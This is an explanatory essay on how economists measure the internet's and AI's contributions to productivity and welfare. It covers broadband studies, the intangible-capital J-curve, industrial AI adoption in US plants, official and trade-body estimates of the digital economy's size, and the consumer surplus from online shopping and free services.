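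People often credit the internet with gains from information technology as a whole. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle writes that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, citing Oliner and Sichel. Their figure of 1.1 points covers all computer hardware, software and communication equipment, and very few American homes had broadband at the time.

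Economists estimate the internet's effect by comparing places or firms that had good connections with others that did not. But rich places and well-run firms usually get connected first, so their better performance may have other causes. The link Clarke and colleagues found between internet access and firm performance has this weakness, and later studies differ mostly in how they try to avoid it.

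In *The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein compared wage growth in American counties from 1995 to 2000 with how many local businesses used the internet for more than email and browsing. Economists often use wages as a stand-in for productivity, since employers can generally pay more where an hour of work produces more. Advanced internet use was associated with substantial wage growth in only about 6 per cent of counties, which already had large populations, high incomes, many educated people and industries that used a lot of computing. It explained over half of the difference in wage growth between those counties and the rest of the country. Forman and colleagues found no relationship in the other counties.

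*The Internet and Local Wages: A Puzzle* linked business use of the internet to wage growth mainly in a few counties that were already well off. This was a puzzle because many people had expected the internet to help remote places catch up. Those counties may have been booming for other reasons, and the boom may have attracted the internet investment. But if complementary investment matters as much as it did for electric power, gains should appear first in places that already had the skills and software to use a fast connection.

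In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad studied the spread of broadband in Norway. The government had limited funds to extend it, so some municipalities got broadband years before others, for reasons that had little to do with how local firms were doing. This made it easier to isolate broadband's effect on firms and workers. Skilled workers became more productive and earned more, while the opposite happened to unskilled workers. The researchers suggest that broadband helps people whose jobs involve solving problems and replaces some of the routine work that others do.

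The results from Africa looked more encouraging. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied the undersea cables that reached the African coast around 2010. They compared people before and after each cable landed, setting those very close to the main cables on land, who could benefit at once, against those a little further away. Employment rose by 6.9 per cent in one group of countries, by 13.2 per cent in another and by 3.1 per cent in South Africa. People with little schooling gained too, though most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations. Data on firms in some countries pointed to more new businesses, higher productivity and more exports.

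David Roodman reanalysed the data in 2024 and reached a much less favourable conclusion. He attributed the original results largely to errors in recording where people lived, a change of satellites that affected the night-time lights data, and a definition of "connected" narrower than the location data could support. The objection is serious because the design depends on knowing whether each person lives within a few hundred metres of a cable. I would not rely much on the size of the African effects until someone resolves the objection.

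Country-level and firm-level studies also disagree. Nina Czernich and colleagues, in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (2011), studied rich countries from 1996 to 2007. They predicted each country's broadband use from its existing telephone and cable television networks, which had been built for other purposes. They found that ten more broadband subscriptions per hundred people raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. Timothy DeStefano, Richard Kneller and Jonathan Timmis, in *Broadband Infrastructure, ICT Use and Firm Performance* (2018), found that information technology made British firms larger but not more productive.

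The country estimate is hard to take at face value. By 2010 the United States and much of western Europe had more than 20 broadband subscriptions per hundred people, up from almost none in the late 1990s. By Czernich and colleagues' figures, that should have added about two percentage points to growth, but growth slowed. Something else could have pulled growth down by more than that, but a simpler explanation is that the estimate is too high. The evidence that broadband helps skilled workers and already prosperous places is stronger than the evidence that it greatly raised national productivity.

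### Why the surge ended

Much of the explanation may be that a reorganisation raises productivity only once. Suppose a new way of working lets a firm produce 14 per cent more per hour, and the economy takes nine years to adopt it. Productivity growth is about 1.5 percentage points higher in each of those years, roughly as it was from 1995 to 2004. When everyone has adopted it, growth returns to its old rate, though output per hour stays 14 per cent higher than it would have been. Gordon similarly argues that the computer revolution had mostly run its course and that its boost to growth lasted only about a decade.

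The official price index showed chip prices falling much more slowly after the mid-2000s, which would suggest that technical progress had slowed. Byrne and colleagues argued that the index understated the fall in prices and that chips were still improving rapidly. Even so, the United States was making less of its own computer and communication equipment, so progress in making it counted for less in American output.

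The slowdown also extended well beyond computers and America. Total factor productivity growth in other industries fell almost to zero after 2004, which was the largest single part of the decline. Syverson counted slowdowns in 29 of 30 rich countries over the same period. Many western European countries had no surge like America's in the 1990s, so the end of a computer boom can't fully explain their slowdowns. The 2008 financial crisis did damage, but the slowdown started before it. Measurement errors don't seem to explain it either. Byrne and co-authors (2016) corrected for known errors, which raised growth in 1995–2004 by more than growth afterwards and made the slowdown slightly larger.

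I think a single nine-year surge fits the definition of a general purpose technology. The definition requires wide use, steady improvement and further invention by users, but it doesn't require national productivity to grow faster for long. Electric power produced one decade of rapid productivity growth in American factories, and then growth slowed sharply. The definition is less helpful for forecasting. Jorgenson and colleagues expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year for the decade after 2007, and in 2013 Byrne and colleagues expected about 1.8 per cent. Both forecasts were too optimistic for the years that followed, although these are some of the best researchers in the field.

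Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, compared labour productivity in the electrification and computer eras and found that its growth had also slowed at about the same stage of electrification, then accelerated again. This gave some hope that computers would bring a second acceleration too. None appeared for most of the 2010s, and one precedent is weak evidence for a prediction.

Productivity growth has picked up to about 2.2 per cent a year since the middle of 2022, according to Syverson (2026) in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. He doubts that AI alone started the pickup, because spending on AI was still small then and more people were changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. It could be the late second wave from computers and the internet, though nobody has shown that. Four years is a short period, and early figures can be wrong, as the first official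 estimate for 1996 was by almost two percentage points.

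## How can measured productivity fall while firms are building something valuable?

Recorded productivity can fall while a firm is building something valuable because statisticians count the people who do the building but not what they build. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of a product a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for five years to redesign how everyone works, so output falls to 90 units a year. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so recorded productivity falls by 10 per cent. When the ten go back to production, the new arrangement lets the 100 workers make 110 units a year, and recorded productivity rises by 22 per cent.

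| | Before | Each year of the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made for sale | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Redesign work, valued in units | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Recorded output per worker | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| True output per worker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

If the redesign is worth what it cost, the firm's true output never fell, because the firm was also building an asset, which had cost it 50 units by the end of five years. If such an asset has to bring in 20 per cent of its cost every year to cover interest and wear, the ten extra units a year are just the normal return on it. Total factor productivity never changed, but a statistician who didn't know about the asset would have reported a slump followed by a boom.

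### Output first, input later

Brynjolfsson and colleagues built this idea into growth accounting. They replaced the usual Y = A × F(K, L) with

Y + φ × I_U = A* × F*(K, U, L)

Y, K and L are still recorded output, capital and labour. I_U is the year's intangible investment, such as the redesign work in the example. φ (phi) is the price of a unit of that investment relative to ordinary output, so φ × I_U is the investment's value. U is the stock of intangible capital firms have built up so far. F* is the rule that turns K, L and U into output, and A* is true total factor productivity. Intangible capital appears on both sides of the equation because it is an output in the year workers create it and an input in the years the firm uses it.

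Statisticians who leave out both I_U and U make two mistakes that pull in opposite directions. The error in measured productivity growth, meaning recorded growth minus true growth, is

error = η × (g_A − g_I) + (1 − η) × s_U × g_U

Here η (eta) is intangible investment as a share of all output, recorded and unrecorded. The growth rates are g_A for recorded total factor productivity, g_I for intangible investment and g_U for the stock of intangible capital. The term s_U is the income this stock earns as a share of recorded output.

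The part that begins with η gives the effect of the missing output. It is negative when intangible investment grows faster than recorded productivity, which is likely when firms start to reorganise around a new technology. The rest of the formula gives the effect of the missing input. It is positive when the stock of intangible capital is growing, because economists then credit productivity with output that the intangible capital helped to make.

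In a made-up economy, recorded productivity grows by 1 per cent a year and intangible investment is 5 per cent of all output. Early on, investment and the stock of intangible capital both grow by 20 per cent a year, and the stock earns income equal to 3 per cent of recorded output. Leaving the investment out of output lowers measured growth by 0.95 percentage points, and leaving the stock out of inputs raises it by 0.57, so true growth is about 1.4 per cent. Years later, investment grows by 3 per cent a year, while the stock grows by 5 per cent and earns income equal to 8 per cent of recorded output. The first omission now lowers measured growth by 0.10 points and the second raises it by 0.38, so true growth is about 0.7 per cent.

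The error turns positive once the missing input, (1 − η) × s_U × g_U, is larger than the missing output, η × (g_I − g_A). In practice this happens some time after the rush of new intangible investment slows. A graph of the error dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the algebra doesn't guarantee this shape, but they expect it because firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it.

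### Using share prices to find the missing capital

Official statistics don't report U, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from what investors pay for companies. Suppose a company owns $1 million of computers and has spent another $2 million on training and redesign. Buyers of its shares and bonds should value the company at $3 million, but only the computers appear on its balance sheet. The ratio of market value to recorded value, here 3, is the multiplier, and the excess over 1 is the amount of intangible capital per dollar of recorded capital. Hall (2001) had used similar reasoning in *The Stock Market and Capital Accumulation* to conclude that American corporations built up large amounts of intangible capital, especially in the 1990s.

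Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared market values with recorded assets in about 268,000 yearly observations of American companies from 1962 to 2017. Investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at almost exactly one dollar, but a dollar of accumulated research and development at $2.16 to $2.84. The value of research and development fell to between $1.51 and $1.95 when the comparison also included accumulated overhead spending. The researchers concluded that each dollar of accumulated research and development is accompanied by about one dollar of intangible capital.

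They had no similar company data for computers and software, so they assumed a multiplier of 10, which means $9 of intangible capital for each recorded dollar. They based it mainly on *Intangible assets* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, 2002), a US study covering 1987 to 1997, which found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4.

To get from the multiplier to productivity, they assumed that intangible capital grows as fast as recorded capital. They also allowed for the fact that economists usually work out capital's share of income as whatever labour doesn't receive, which mixes the earnings of intangible capital with those of machines. True growth is then

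g_A* = (1 − η) × g_A + η × (g_I − g_K)

where g_K is the growth of recorded capital. On this formula, official figures understate productivity growth whenever intangible investment grows faster than g_K and g_A added together.

The adjusted level of total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the gap, raising the adjusted level by about 12.4 per cent by early 2017, while hardware raised it by about 3.2 per cent. Research and development made almost no difference, even though it goes with a lot of intangible capital. Companies have increased their research spending steadily for decades, so the output and input missing from the official figures nearly cancel out. Software investment has mostly grown much faster than other investment since the 1990s. At the end of that decade,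 official figures understated productivity growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year because of software alone.

| Total factor productivity, growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for intangible capital | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

The adjustment raises growth in both periods, but more in the earlier one, which makes the slowdown after 2004 slightly worse. A measurement error can explain a slowdown only if it grows at about the time the slowdown begins, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such change around 2004.

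By these estimates, the official figures understated productivity growth during the surge of 1995–2004, because firms were adding new intangible capital even faster than they were benefiting from the old. If the surge had come mainly from the benefits of earlier reorganisation, the official figures should have overstated growth.

### Are the share prices right?

These estimates depend on the multiplier, which in turn depends on investors valuing companies correctly. Economists were already arguing about this during the boom. *E-Capital* (Hall, 2000) linked the rise in share prices to companies putting new software-based technologies to use. *The Stock Market and Investment in the New Economy* (Cummins and Bond, 2000) compared the view that intangible investment explained high share prices with the view that prices had risen too far. If they had, the gap between a company's market value and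 its recorded assets would be partly a mistake by investors. Technology shares then collapsed. If share prices measured intangible capital accurately, American companies must have lost a huge amount of it in about two years, although few had undone their reorganisations.

The evidence for the multiplier of 10 ends in 1997, before the worst of the dot-com bubble, so the bubble is less likely to explain it. But investors may pay more for companies with many computers for other reasons, such as better management or less competition. The model assumes perfect competition, so it counts the value of a monopoly as intangible capital. The multiplier for research spending also varied a lot from year to year, which is odd if it measures skills and routines, which change slowly.

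Other estimates of the multiplier are lower. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) suggested in *Beyond Computation* that official figures understate the capital tied to computers "by a factor of five or more". Peng's minimum of $1.70 for each dollar of hardware is far below $9, though it measures spending rather than market value. Most of that $1.70 was software and databases, which national accounts now mostly include.

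The adjustment shrinks roughly in proportion to the assumed intangible capital. With a multiplier of 5, the 12.4 per cent for software would be about 5 per cent, and with a multiplier of 2 it would be a little over 1 per cent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that official figures have understated the level of productivity, but the 15.9 per cent is more an illustration than a measurement. The true figure could also be higher, because the method misses any intangible capital that has no connection to recorded assets.

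### Can the J-curve excuse anything?

Early productivity figures also look the same whether or not the investment is any good. In the example, the ten workers could have spent five years on a plan that nobody could use. Recorded output would still have been 90 units a year, and the managers could have used the J-curve to explain the low output each year.

The model also doesn't limit how long the dip can last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that software began causing official statistics to understate productivity in the 1990s, and that the gap between true and official productivity was still widening in 2017. Someone could therefore claim for decades that a technology is still in the dip.

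American output grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a difference worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar would therefore have been enough to explain the entire shortfall in 2017. They thought this was not implausible, though they doubted that AI could explain much in earlier years. With the multiplier of 10 that they used for software, the same arithmetic would explain the shortfall at least twice over. The argument can explain so large a shortfall from so little recorded investment that it is too flexible to show that AI was the cause.

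The theory does rule some things out, though. Applied to research and development, it implies almost no error in measured productivity, where a theory that could explain away any result would have implied a large one. It also predicts that recorded growth will eventually overshoot true growth, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that this happened with computer hardware for parts of the two decades before 2017. They suggest testing whether a technology is general purpose by checking whether investment in it comes with substantial intangible capital. But the evidence for that would again come from share prices, which also rise when investors are wrongly optimistic.

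Evidence from inside firms is more useful, because researchers can check what happened to the firms that made the investment.

### What happened in factories that adopted AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied American manufacturers using surveys they helped the Census Bureau design. The main survey covered about 28,500 plants in 2021, before today's chatbots were released. It asked about systems that learn from data, such as machine vision for inspecting products and software for scheduling maintenance. After weighting the sample to represent the whole sector, they found that only 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that plants already using cloud computing and predictive software were more likely to adopt it.

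They combined the answers into an index of AI use and estimated its effect on productivity in several ways. Each estimate in the table is the effect of one standard deviation more AI use, which is roughly how much a plant's or firm's use typically differs from the average.

| Comparison | Businesses covered | Change with more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | About 28,500 plants | Total factor productivity 1.3% lower |
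| Plants on the margin of adopting, 2021 | About 3% of those plants | Total factor productivity about 44% lower |
| The same firm in 2012 and 2017 | About 55,000 firms | Productivity about 2% lower |
| Growth from 2017 to 2021 | Surviving firms among those | Labour productivity growth 0.3 points higher |

The first comparison adjusts for differences in size, industry, capital, other digital technology and management. It could still understate the loss if better-run plants adopt AI first.

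To get round this, McElheran and colleagues used a question about what was stopping plants from adopting AI. Plants that didn't mention a lack of AI expertise used somewhat more AI. If that expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI, comparing the two groups isolates the effect of adoption. This gave the loss of 44 per cent. It applies only to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, which tended to have less of their information in digital form than the average plant. The April 2025 version put the loss at around 60 percentage points, a figure that still circulates. It is probably the same kind of estimate before conversion from logarithms to percentages.

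The 44 per cent figure is an unreliable estimate of the loss, with a margin of error from about 13 to 65 per cent. Only 12 per cent of plants named a lack of expertise, so the comparison group includes plants that had ruled out AI because of its cost or because they saw no use for it, and these may differ in other ways. McElheran and colleagues ran sensible checks. For example, they found no clear link between expertise and either AI use or productivity in small workshops that make goods to order, as expected if the method works. The comparison of each firm with itself is easier to believe and suggests a loss of about 2 per cent.

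Part of the productivity loss was real. With more AI use, plants held more half-finished goods, which suggests that production was getting stuck between stages. They also bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old gave up some management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of these routines accounts for about half of the productivity loss at older plants. They attribute the early losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement".

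Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the cost of disruption as a kind of intangible asset, because a competitor who wanted the same working system would have to go through the disruption too. That is reasonable when the plant learns something lasting from the disruption, but not for the routines it abandons, which were intangible capital that the plant lost. Official statistics also missed that loss, so true output at those plants may have been even lower than recorded output.

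In McElheran and colleagues' data for 2012 to 2017, AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity in older ones. Young firms have fewer established routines to disrupt, much as a manufacturer without a steam-powered factory had less reason to delay building an electric one.

The evidence is weakest for the recovery. Firms that used AI by 2017 grew only slightly faster over the next four years. Their extra growth in labour productivity was less than a fifth of the earlier loss, and the same was true of their sales. These figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, so they probably overstate the gains from AI. They are consistent with the bottom of a J-curve and the start of a rise, but by 2021 the average adopter had not yet recovered its losses.

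## How much is the internet worth if we count what is sold through it?

American retailers sold about $1.34 trillion of goods online in the year to September 2026, and by the last official count the "digital economy" made up 10 per cent of GDP. Figures like these are reasonable counts of money changing hands but poor measures of what the internet added, because much of the money would have changed hands anyway. People often quote them as the value of the internet because the national accounts have no category for it and its effect on productivity is hard to isolate.

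### Access and advertising

The narrowest estimate counts what people pay to be connected, which was tiny for a long time. Internet access made up only 0.2 per cent of American consumer spending in the mid-2000s, according to the journalist David Walker. This spending understates the internet's value, because a subscription can be worth far more than its price. It can also overstate new economic activity, because many subscribers were already paying for an older connection.

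Most early broadband customers had switched from dial-up, a slower service over the telephone line, so the economists Shane Greenstein and Ryan McDevitt subtracted the lost dial-up revenue when they estimated how much GDP broadband had created. Suppose a household paid $20 a month for dial-up and now pays $45 for broadband. The provider reports $45 of broadband revenue, but only $25 of it is new. If the household would have paid up to $35 extra for the faster service, it also gains $10 of consumer surplus.

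On this reasoning, the Technology Policy Institute's *The Broadband Bonus* estimates that broadband added about $10 billion a year to GDP and another $5 billion in consumer surplus. Walker puts revenue in the study at $39 billion a year, so only about a quarter of it was new. He gives $7 billion, or about $25 a person, as the upper estimate of the surplus. Other studies had found larger effects, mostly because they credited broadband with everything people gained from the internet, including what they already had on dial-up. Greenstein and McDevitt's method can miss gains from better search engines and other sites, which make the same connection more useful, because access fees may not reflect them.

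Advertising revenue covers the search engines, social networks and news sites that charge their users nothing. But it measures what users' attention is worth to advertisers, and a search engine may earn a few cents from an answer that saves someone an afternoon. Much of this revenue also used to go to newspapers and television. Adding advertising to online sales would count some spending twice. If a retailer pays a search engine $8 to help sell a $100 coat, it has to recover the $8 from the price of the coat, so the $100 already includes the advertisement.

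### What a $100 sale adds

The Census Bureau estimates online retail sales every quarter. It counts a sale as online if the buyer placed the order, or agreed the price and terms, over the internet, by email or through a similar system, according to the notes to *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2025) in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. An order for a washing machine on a shop's website counts even if the buyer pays on delivery.

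US online retail sales were $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seasonally adjusted (EconoTimes, *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows*, 2026). They made up 17.1 per cent of all retail sales in the second quarter (Census Bureau, *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales*, 2026) and nearly 18 per cent in the third (PYMNTS, *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth*, 2026). Without seasonal adjustment, they rose from $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 1999, when the series begins, to $365 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (FRED, *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, 2026).

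Each $100 of these sales does not necessarily mean that the internet added $100 to the economy. In a made-up example, Anna buys a coat for $100, and American firms make and deliver everything involved.

| Where the $100 goes | Coat bought in a shop | Coat bought online |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $60 | $60 |
| Other suppliers, such as landlords, delivery firms and advertisers | $15 | $22 |
| The retailer's own wages and profit | $25 | $18 |
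| **Total added to GDP** | **$100** | **$100** |

An online retailer that sells a coat for $100, after paying $60 to the manufacturer and $22 to the delivery firm and other suppliers, has a value added of $18. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, defines value added as what a business generates after paying for the materials and services it used up. If the coat came from a foreign factory, the $60 would not count toward American GDP.

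Value added still doesn't measure the internet's contribution to GDP. If Anna would otherwise have bought the coat in a shop, GDP is $100 in both cases, so the internet has added nothing. Economists call this displacement. Even if she wouldn't have bought a coat, she would probably have spent most of the $100 on something else. Online sales raise GDP only if they free people or buildings to produce other things, or if new products and lower costs lead the economy to produce more.

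Displacement was easy to see in 2020, when the pandemic closed many shops and people bought online what they could no longer buy in person. Online retail sales rose by about $230 billion, or 42 per cent, according to Census figures, while real GDP fell by 2.2 per cent. GDP might well have fallen further without online shops, but not by $230 billion. PYMNTS's headline about e-commerce and retail growth needs the same caution, since retail sales would not have grown by a third less without e-commerce.

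### The official digital economy

The Bureau of Economic Analysis avoided the first of these errors by measuring value added. For several years it published a separate account that picked out the digital parts of GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) describes four groups:

- computer hardware, software and communication equipment
- e-commerce, both retail and between businesses
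- digital services that customers pay for, such as cloud computing, telephone and internet service
- the budgets of federal civilian agencies that directly support the digital economy

The US digital economy accounted for $2.6 trillion in 2022, or 10.0 per cent of GDP, and 8.9 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Digital Economy*. Software made up 24 per cent of the total, telecommunications 18 per cent and e-commerce between businesses 16 per cent. There is no newer official figure. The agency's *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics* lists the digital economy account among the products cut for lack of money or staff, with an announcement date of July 2024.

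The "digital economy" total in this account differs from what the internet contributed. It includes telephone calls, software that runs machines that aren't connected to anything, and a wholesaler's sale to a shop that has always ordered from it and now does so through a website. But if a farmer uses online prices to sell a crop at a better time, the gain is counted under farming instead.

The share also depends heavily on the definition. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2019) put the digital economy at 6.9 per cent of GDP in 2017, up from 5.9 per cent in 1997, counting only goods and services that were "primarily digital". In August 2020 the agency added all retail and wholesale e-commerce and an estimate of cloud services, according to *Measuring the digital economy in the United States*. By 2022 the share was three percentage points higher than in 2017, after rising by one point in the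 previous twenty years, and the new definition probably explains much of that increase.

A technology's share of GDP also becomes a worse guide to how much people use it as the technology gets cheaper. From 1998 to 2017 the digital economy's real value added grew by 9.9 per cent a year, against 2.3 per cent for the whole economy. Over twenty years, those rates multiply output by about 6.6 and 1.6. At constant prices the digital economy's share of GDP would have roughly quadrupled, but it rose by only about a sixth, because digital goods and services kept getting cheaper relative to everything else.

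### Shares of all GDP

Trade associations have published totals for the internet as a whole. The Internet Association, which represented American internet companies, put their sector at $966 billion, or 6 per cent of GDP, in 2014. Its chief economist, Christopher Hooton, repeats the 6 per cent in *Refreshing Our Understanding of the Internet Economy* but elsewhere in the paper dates the data to 2012. In *Measuring The U.S. Internet Sector*, Hooton (2019) raised the share to 10.1 per cent for 2018, a result the Internet Association announced in *The Internet Sector Created 6 Million Jobs, $2.1 Trillion In GDP* (2019). The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for online advertising, reported a still higher share (IAB, 2021).

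| Source | Year measured | Total | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Association, 2015 study | 2014 | $966 billion | 6% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, old definition | 2017 | $1.35 trillion | 6.9% |
| Internet Association, 2019 study | 2018 | $2.1 trillion | 10.1% |
| IAB | 2020 | $2.45 trillion | 12% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, wider definition | 2022 | $2.6 trillion | 10.0% |

The Internet Association's total more than doubled in four years, which would mean growth of about 21 per cent a year, while the official digital economy grew at less than half that rate. The 2019 study used a new method, so much of the jump is probably a change in what the association counted. The official figure, unlike the association's, left out ride-sharing and other parts of the "sharing" economy, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2019). IAB's definition is broad too. Its *Measuring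 the Digital Economy* (2025) has sections on online dating, ticketing, health and education, and a chapter on jobs and GDP that depend on the internet.

Hooton found earlier estimates "reassuringly similar" and argued that they were probably too low. But Hooton's paper also cites a study by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that put the internet's share of American business value added in 2011 at anywhere from 3.2 to 13.2 per cent, depending on how much the researchers included. A fourfold range for one country in one year means that the estimate depends mostly on the definition.

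Hooton's own estimate for mobile internet and apps, 3.11 per cent of GDP in 2015, is even less secure. It starts from a consultants' study for Facebook, which estimated that each smartphone or tablet adds $11,262 to GDP over five years. Hooton multiplied this by about 274 million American devices and assigned 85 per cent of the result to services. Someone who owned both a phone and a tablet counted twice at full value. Rich people and rich countries also buy more phones, so a statistical link between phones and GDP may partly reflect the effect of income on phone purchases.

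The widest claim is that a large share of GDP *depends* on the internet. Hardly any firm now works without it, so a loose enough definition would bring the share close to 100 per cent. The same is true of electricity and running water, and the three shares would then add up to nearly 300 per cent. Walker writes that pharmacies in Kashmir soon began to run out of medicine after India's government cut off the internet there in August 2019. They had managed without it 25 years earlier, when their suppliers took orders in other ways. A sudden cut-off shows how much people have reorganised around a technology, not how much better off it has made them.

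Greenstein told Walker that asking how much the whole internet is worth is no longer "a well-grounded question". Economists usually value a product by imagining that it disappears while everything else stays the same. That works for one brand of cereal but not for the internet, because almost everything else would change if the internet disappeared.

### What shoppers gain

There is a better answer to the narrower question of how much buyers gain from being able to shop online as well as in person. Dolfen, Einav and colleagues (2023) estimated this gain in *Assessing the Gains from E-Commerce*, using payments on the Visa card network in the United States from 2007 to 2017, excluding debit purchases made with a PIN. The data cover about 36 billion transactions a year and, by 2017, some 22 per cent of all consumer spending. They include each transaction's amount, merchant and place, but not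 the items bought or their prices.

The researchers had no prices, so they used distance instead. A trip to a shop costs time and petrol, which they put at $3.18 for each mile between home and shop, counting the journey both ways. Shoppers who live far from a shop therefore face a higher total price there than those who live next door, while both pay the same on the website.

Dolfen and colleagues first looked at chains that sell both online and in shops. People living within a mile of a chain's shop made about 7 per cent of their purchases from that chain online, while people 40 to 50 miles away made about 30 per cent online. The researchers used this rise with distance to calculate that having the website as an option was worth 5.8 miles of distance per purchase, or about $18 on an average purchase of $77. Chains of this kind with a shop within 50 miles of the buyer took only about a tenth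 of Visa spending, so the gain in convenience was at most 0.4 per cent of all consumption.

Most online shopping isn't of this kind. In 2014, 88 per cent of online spending went to merchants where the same card had spent nothing in person. To value access to these extra merchants, Dolfen and colleagues used a model in which people like variety but find it increasingly troublesome to deal with more merchants. The gain, as a share of consumption, is

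gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^e − 1, where e = ((φ − 1) ÷ φ) × (1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here s is the share of consumer spending that takes place online. σ (sigma) measures how readily people switch between an online merchant and a physical one when the cost of either changes. φ (phi) measures how quickly the trouble of adding merchants grows.

A higher σ means a smaller gain. If a website and a shop were almost interchangeable, a slight advantage would move people online, so their move would be weak evidence of a large benefit. Dolfen and colleagues estimated σ at 4.3 from how purchases shift with distance, and φ at 1.74 from how people who spend more divide the extra money between new merchants and the ones they already use. With these values e is about 0.13. Online spending, including flights, hotels and other travel, was almost 8 per cent of consumption in 2017. Putting in s = 0.08 gives a gain of about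 1.1 per cent.

Their own figure is 1.06 per cent of consumption, or about $1,150 per household in 2017. That is around 14 per cent of online spending, so Anna would gain about $14 from her $100 coat if it were typical. The same percentage of the $1.34 trillion of online retail sales in the latest year would be roughly $190 billion. This is only a rough guide, because the 14 per cent is from 2017 and covers travel too.

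Very little of the gain shows up as extra GDP. Dolfen and colleagues estimate that online shopping saves about 5 billion miles of driving a year, which if anything reduces petrol sales.

The result is sensitive to σ. Using the estimate of 6.1 for switching between two physical shops reduces the gain to 0.68 per cent. The estimated gain may also be too low, because people who choose to live near their favourite shops would make σ look higher than it is. Allowing σ to differ between types of goods hardly changed the total gain.

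Richer households gained more, mainly because they did a much larger share of their spending online. The gain was 1.32 per cent of consumption for households with incomes above $50,000 and 0.45 per cent for the rest. It was also larger in densely populated counties, at 1.07 per cent, than in thinly populated ones, at 0.67 per cent, even though people in remote places have fewer shops nearby. The wage gains that Forman and colleagues linked to the internet followed a similar pattern.

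The study can't measure what shop owners lost, because its model assumes that shops open and close until the average shop makes no profit. In the model, online competition closes about 3.4 per cent of physical shops over the decade but costs their owners nothing. In reality, owners with a lease and a stockroom lost money, and some of their staff lost jobs.

The 1.1 per cent estimate also leaves out any gain from lower prices, because it assumes that a chain charges the same online and in its shops. Jo, Matsumura and Weinstein estimated that people in Japan gained 0.3 per cent of consumption in 2014 by buying from the cheapest seller in any city. If American shoppers gained as much from lower prices, the total would be closer to 1.4 per cent of consumption than 1.1.

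## How do economists put a figure on what people get from the internet for free?

Online shops leave a record of prices and sales, but search engines, maps, email and social networks mostly charge nothing, and some free sites, such as Wikipedia, don't even carry advertising. Economists therefore value these services by what else people give up to use them. Some use time, because an hour online could have been spent on something else. Others offer people money to stop using a service and see how much it takes. Published estimates of a typical American user's gain range from about $50 to about $32,000 a year.

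### What an hour online costs

In early 2005, American internet subscribers spent about 7.7 hours a week online for personal reasons, or 6.9 per cent of their waking time, according to a mail survey of more than 60,000 households. Internet access fees made up only about 0.3 per cent of their spending. Goolsbee and Klenow (2006), in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, concluded that using the internet mainly took time rather than money.

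Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so an extra hour online cost them no money. Goolsbee and Klenow assumed that subscribers could have worked instead, and so priced an hour online at an hour's wage. A lawyer then gives up more pay by browsing for an hour than a shop assistant does, and should browse less. In the survey, as expected, subscribers with higher incomes spent less of their leisure time online, although they spent more time online for work.

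The size of that difference gives an estimate of σ, which measures how readily people switch between the internet and everything else when the cost of one changes. Goolsbee and Klenow's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.6, and they also tried 2.

The next step is to ask how far the cost of an hour online would have to rise before people gave it up. If L is the share of waking time that people spend online, a 1 per cent rise in the cost cuts that time by about σ × (1 − L) per cent. With L = 0.069 and σ = 1.3, the cut is 1.21 per cent. If demand keeps falling along a straight line, time online reaches zero when the cost has risen by 1 ÷ 1.21, or 83 per cent. The most valuable hour is therefore worth 83 per cent more than it costs, the least valuable is worth just what it costs, and the average gain is half of 83 per cent. Multiplying that by the share of time spent online gives

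surplus = 0.5 × L ÷ (σ × (1 − L))

which comes to 0.5 × 0.069 ÷ 1.21, or 2.9 per cent. This is a share of full income, meaning a person's income plus the value of their leisure time at their wage. With σ = 2 the surplus is 1.9 per cent. At the median full income in the survey, the range is $2,500 to $3,800 a year. Someone who works a 40-hour week has a full income nearly three times their earnings, so the gain is worth roughly 5 to 8 per cent of what they earn.

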